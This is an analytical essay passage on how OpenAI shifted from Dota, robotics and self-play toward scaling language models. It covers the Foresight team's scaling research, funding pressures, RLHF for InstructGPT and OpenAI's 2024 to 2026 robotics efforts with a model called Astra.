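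Brockman's documented role was to help build the large systems for Dota and plan the hardware, staff and data centres that OpenAI would need. Altman's was to raise the money. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that Altman was working on a fundraising structure, and by the end of that year Altman was negotiating with Microsoft. Their work made very large models possible, but neither man seems to have chosen language as the thing to scale, and neither co-wrote the GPT, GPT-2, scaling-law or GPT-3 papers.

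### The safety motive

Some of the people who favoured scale were worried about AI. Zaremba told Gradient Dissent that one of OpenAI's safety efforts had tried to foresee what it would take to build AGI. The people involved looked at how results depended on resources and realised that scaling models up could make them much better. He said this realisation was "in some sense" a result of safety work.

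He was almost certainly describing the Foresight team, whose work one of its members, Danny Hernandez, explained in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The team consisted mostly of former physicists, who wanted to understand machine learning rather than set records with it. It was one of several safety teams, and others worked on making systems respond well to human feedback, finding out what individual artificial neurons do, and letting a system explore without causing damage.

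The team found that the computation used to train the largest AI systems had grown about 300,000-fold since 2012. It also found that a quantity called the gradient noise scale predicts how many computers can usefully share one training run. Harder tasks can use more computers, and Hernandez recalled that Dota could use roughly a thousand times as many as recognising handwritten digits. The same team produced the scaling laws for language models. Hernandez hoped that such measurements would help researchers and governments make decisions, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, wanted governments to start making their own.

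In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback all began as safety projects and then brought OpenAI commercial success. Many of the people most afraid of AI came to feel that Altman had co-opted their work for something opposed to their values. Hao also criticizes them. She argues that they and the enthusiasts both regarded AGI as increasingly inevitable and claimed the moral authority to control its development themselves.

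Altman had used this reasoning before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Once people accept that premise, evidence that AI is becoming more powerful makes them want to build it sooner, and it's hard to think of a result that would have persuaded them to stop.

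Hernandez had answered a version of this criticism five years before the book. He said that better predictions make a laboratory both safer and more capable, that safety and capability are hard to separate, and that the effort people put into each is what counts. Zaremba made a similar point about control, saying that customers also want a model that doesn't behave wildly when asked an unusual question.

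This is a reasonable defence of measuring the trend, but not of following it as far as GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had found their scaling laws with models no larger than GPT-2, so OpenAI could have published the forecast, warned governments and waited. Instead, it trained GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Someone might still have had a safety reason for this, such as wanting cautious people to reach the most capable systems first, but that reason depends on the belief in an unavoidable race that Hao criticises.

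Amodei and Altman also seem to have wanted scale for different reasons, though they agreed on building GPT-3. According to *Gods and Demons*, Amodei took the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation much more seriously than Altman did, and he favoured developing the technology quickly while limiting its use. He and the other founders of Anthropic objected to Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal.

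### Where the need for money came in

OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that a non-profit could not pay for what they wanted to build. In 2016 Microsoft had offered them $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, but Sutskever now expected hardware spending to rise exponentially. In July 2017 Brockman proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company that combined AI research with hardware, starting in 2018.

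Musk agreed in principle, but the talks collapsed in September because he wanted control. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to him and Altman that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their decisions. In January 2018 Musk told them OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left the following month and later told them they needed billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it".

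OpenAI has an interest in this story because it makes the for-profit company look necessary, but the emails from 2017 support it. In them, Sutskever asks for far more computing power because of Dota, a year before the first GPT paper. The need for money therefore came before the choice of language models. It can't have caused OpenAI to start working on them, because the founders would have needed the billions anyway if self-play had led to AGI as they expected.

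In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, five months after GPT-2 and three months after OpenAI Five beat the Dota champions. Tag1, a technology company, quotes an internal email from that year in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale" and admitted that he had earlier been dismissive of the approach. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that this was why he wanted to make the deal. Bill Gates reportedly warned Nadella that he would "burn this billion dollars".

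Language models became more attractive to OpenAI once it could sell them. In June 2020 it began offering companies access to GPT-3 over the internet, and in September it granted Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model. It decided to stop robotics research the next month. Businesses could try GPT-3 on all kinds of writing, whereas there were few obvious customers for a program that plays a single video game or a robotic hand that usually drops the Rubik's Cube before solving it.

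This order of events fits a commercial motive but doesn't establish one. Zaremba and OpenAI's spokesperson gave data and research progress as the reasons for closing robotics, and neither mentioned sales. OpenAI wasn't obviously short of cash. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that it had enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth", and Microsoft's $1 billion investment came later. Money more plausibly affected how OpenAI divided its staff and computers in 2020 than whether it could afford a robotics team.

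### Why Google did not do it first

If money and computing power had been enough, Google would probably have built GPT-3. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, more than 150 times as many as OpenAI. Google researchers had also just published the transformer. DeepMind could draw on Google's resources, but its best-known project of the following two years was AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft.

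Google also built large language models, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. By late 2019 it had one with 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. OpenAI then built GPT-3, which was roughly ten times larger than Microsoft's model. Even then, Gwern (2020), an independent writer who follows AI closely, noted that GPT-3 appeared "to remarkably little interest from researchers".

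People who saw the evidence did not all reach the same conclusion, which is the best argument for Hao's account. But OpenAI's researchers had discovered the scaling laws and could study the curves before publishing them in January 2020, so the company's seemingly stronger faith may partly reflect what it already knew.

OpenAI also had a different idea of how to use computing power. Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that Google's advantage used to be its ability to run many experiments, but that this was "not a great advantage" and one very large experiment mattered more. He had also heard that jobs at Google Brain could use up DeepMind's share of the machines, so Google's larger total did not mean that any one team could use it. Google could have paid for GPT-3 many times over, but someone there would probably have had to take computers away from many other projects to train it.

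## Whether it was a reversal, and what the dates show

OpenAI worked on robots and language at the same time for more than three years, and for about two of those years it also trained agents to play Dota 2.

| Year | Games | Robotics | Language | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Universe (December) | Goal of a robot that does basic housework | – | Microsoft offers cheap computing |
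| 2017 | One-on-one Dota 2 bot plays professionals (August) | Roboschool, a robot simulator (May) | Review-writing network (April) | Talks with Musk on a for-profit company collapse (September) |
| 2018 | OpenAI Five starts training (June) | Hand turns a block (July) | GPT (June) | Musk leaves (February) |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five beats OG (April) | Hand turns a Rubik's Cube (October) | GPT-2 (February) | For-profit company (March); Microsoft invests $1 billion (July) |
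| 2020 | – | Decision to stop (October) | Scaling laws (January); GPT-3 paper (May) | GPT-3 goes on sale (June); Microsoft licence (September) |
| 2021 | – | Closure becomes public (July) | Codex, which writes computer code | More than 300 apps use GPT-3 |

### The order of events

The games work ended first, probably not because of language models. In December 2018, before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Altman was already promising Musk a last Dota tournament. OpenAI retired its Dota system after it beat the world champions, 13 months before the GPT-3 paper. The project had reached its goal, which is enough to explain why it ended.

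The first GPT did not change OpenAI's priorities straight away either. It came out in the same month that OpenAI began the ten-month training run for OpenAI Five. If language results led the company to change direction, they did so later, with GPT-2 at the earliest.

OpenAI also had to commit to GPT-3 before anyone could see how well it worked, so GPT-3's results can't explain the decision to build it. GPT-2 and the scaling curves were reasons to build it only for people willing to bet a great deal on a trend continuing. This part of the chronology therefore favours Hao's emphasis on belief.

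The robotics decision is different, because it came five months after the GPT-3 paper. Zaremba and his colleagues had seen the results by then, which favours his explanation. But OpenAI also began selling GPT-3 during those months, so the dates can't show whether it was responding to the model's research results or to its revenue. They also don't show whether OpenAI would have closed the team anyway, since the robot hand's last major result was a year old. Internal plans and budgets from the summer of 2020 would be much better evidence.

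### One strategy or two

Dota and GPT can look like two uses of the same strategy, which is to take a method that already works and make it much larger. Berner and colleagues describe the Dota project this way, writing that the key was to "scale existing reinforcement learning systems to unprecedented levels". They expected scale to matter even more as tasks became harder. By their count, OpenAI Five's network was 20 times as large as AlphaGo's and trained for 25 times as long.

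Greg Brockman had connected the two lines of work by November 2017, seven months before GPT. In the Y Combinator interview about the Dota bot, he brought up the network that had learned to recognize sentiment by predicting the text of Amazon reviews. He said that the effect disappeared in a slightly smaller model, and that nobody knew what a larger one would do because "we can't run those models yet". His emails to Musk were about self-play, but he clearly already thought that language models might improve with size.

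The closest technical link is *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei wrote with the Dota team. It sets out the mathematics behind the gradient noise scale, the Foresight team's guide to how many computers to use. Each adjustment to a network uses a batch of examples, and each example gives a slightly different estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. A larger batch averages out these differences and can be split among more machines. Beyond some size, though, the estimate is so good that extra examples are mostly wasted.

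The gradient noise scale estimates where that happens. Its simplified form is B<sub>noise</sub> = tr(Σ)/|G|², where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient across examples and |G| is the length of the true gradient. A step with a batch of size B makes 1/(1 + B<sub>noise</sub>/B) of the greatest possible progress. When the batch size equals the noise scale, each step makes half the possible progress. A batch ten times as large raises that to 91% but requires ten times as much computation per step.

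McCandlish and two colleagues tested the formula on image recognition, text, Atari games and Dota 2, so OpenAI was measuring games and language with the same tools before it turned towards language. The formula predicted the largest useful batch to within roughly a factor of ten. All three researchers co-wrote the scaling laws paper 13 months later. The Dota team gained less from large batches than it had hoped. In early training, a batch eight times as large made learning only about 2.5 times as fast.

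Staff also moved between the projects. Sutskever, Christopher Berner and Scott Gray co-wrote both the Dota paper and the GPT-3 paper. Jakub Pachocki, another member of the Dota team, later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Rafał Józefowicz had gone the other way, from the review-writing network to the handwritten Dota bot.

OpenAI also reused PPO, the algorithm that had trained both OpenAI Five and the robot hand. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what a user asks instead of merely continuing the text. This was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it had three stages:

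1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

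The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3, in 21% of cases compared with 41%. But PPO made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation, so the researchers mixed in more next-word prediction to limit the decline.

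Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers originally developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang's co-authors included John Schulman, who led the PPO paper, and Peter Welinder and Alex Ray, who had worked on the robot hand.

But PPO did much less in InstructGPT than in Dota. OpenAI Five started by acting at random and learned almost everything by playing. InstructGPT started from a network that could already write, and reinforcement learning changed which of its possible answers it gave. OpenAI had given up learning from scratch in simulators, which had been central to its earlier work. According to a second VentureBeat article on the closure, OpenAI researchers had written in 2017 that training entirely in simulation, followed by a little self-calibration in the real world, could produce general-purpose robots.

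OpenAI also scaled different things in the two projects. GPT-3 had about 1,100 times as many parameters as OpenAI Five but took only about five times as much compute to train. OpenAI trained the fairly small Dota network on an enormous number of games, whereas it trained GPT-3 on text that people had already written.

OpenAI enlarged known methods both before and after the shift, but that description also fits Google's large language models and many other projects, so it leaves out some of what mattered about OpenAI's choice. OpenAI kept its engineering, many of its people and its main reinforcement learning algorithm, but reversed its view of where a system's knowledge should come from.

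### A dead end or an early start

OpenAI later returned to reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, using it to train language models. In September 2024 it released o1, trained this way to reason at length before answering. Jerry Tworek, an author of the Rubik's Cube paper, helped lead that work. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains the general method. A model attempts problems with clear correct answers, such as coding tasks or proofs, and earns a reward when a program confirms its answer. The article credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

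OpenAI had wanted Universe to lead to agents that could use computers. Pretraining later supplied the groundwork that Universe's agents had lacked, so Universe looks more like an early attempt than a dead end. We can't yet say the same of learning from scratch, because today's models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion for a company that will try to do without human data, according to Transformer, but the company has no product yet.

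Robotics is harder to judge. Ted Xiao, a scientist at Google's robotics division, told VentureBeat in 2021 that OpenAI's work on language and code might produce more capable systems that it could later apply to robots. Google took a step in that direction two years later. Its researchers trained an image-processing language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it produced movements for a robot arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

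OpenAI rebuilt a robotics team in 2024 and partnered with Figure, a humanoid robot maker. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own robot AI. That month OpenAI began setting up a laboratory in San Francisco, where about 100 people eventually worked in three shifts to collect robot data. Business Insider reported this in January 2026, according to *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网. The project resembles what Zaremba had said he would do if he ran a robotics company.

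In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded its stand-alone robotics team for a second time. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the researchers joined the company's main research group and the hardware staff joined its applied division. OpenAI said this would speed up its robotics work, and Altman still hopes to show a humanoid robot in 2027. At the start of the year, its researchers expected to build on video models such as Sora. They changed this plan when general models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly.

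The evidence for that is mixed. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in an Nvidia study, Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts on a simulated benchmark, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models. Astra scored 66.3% when it generated the actions directly, without OpenAI's coding tool Codex, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026). It did much worse on physical tasks. In a pilot study described in *VICTR* (2026), Astra always identified the right objects, but put a square on a peg only 20% of the time and never finished a sorting task.

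Astra also struggles with the sort of task that OpenAI trained its robot hand to do. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) found that it had trouble coordinating finger contacts when it controlled a hand directly. It did better when paired with a policy trained for the hand, succeeding in five of ten trials. Astra was also slow. A 30-second run of a simulated robot took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, so the simulator had to pause for nearly three hours in total. Nobody has tested Astra and OpenAI's 2018 system on the same hand, but the older system at least worked in real time, so specialised robot learning had solved part of a problem that general models still haven't.

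Covariant shows what staying with robots could look like. Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, who had all worked at OpenAI, founded the company in 2017 with Tianhao Zhang. It sold software for robots that pick goods in warehouses, and its customers' robots produced training data as they worked. In 2024 it introduced an 8-billion-parameter model trained on text, images, video and robot data to predict what comes next, much as GPT does with text. Later that year Amazon hired Abbeel, Chen and Duan along with about a quarter of the staff, and licensed Covariant's technology.

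Robot data could be collected, but doing so took years and required running a robotics business, and the data came mostly from one kind of job. That supports Zaremba's view that a robotics company should have continued the work but OpenAI should not have. Covariant also eventually used a method close to OpenAI's language work, which suggests that the two routes were less opposed than they seemed in 2020.

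Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, has since questioned how far scaling can go. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and expected another age of research to follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). These dates fit the field better than they fit OpenAI, which was already scaling up its Dota training in 2018. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. He now runs a company that aims to find what is missing. If he is right, language models were an excellent investment for OpenAI in 2020 but not a complete route to AGI. In 2026, the publication Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working.

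Later success can't show whether OpenAI's 2020 decision to leave robotics was a good one. ChatGPT's success shows that language models had far more potential than many people thought, but OpenAI might have built it just as quickly while keeping a small robotics team. Astra's skills suggest that leaving robotics set OpenAI back less than it might have, because some ability to control robots came with general progress. Nobody at OpenAI could have counted on that in October 2020, when GPT-3 could process only text.

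In 2026 OpenAI at least had tests of a general model controlling robots. But Shao also reports that the company had just lost $10.9 billion in a quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing, so research results and the need for money once again supported the same decision.
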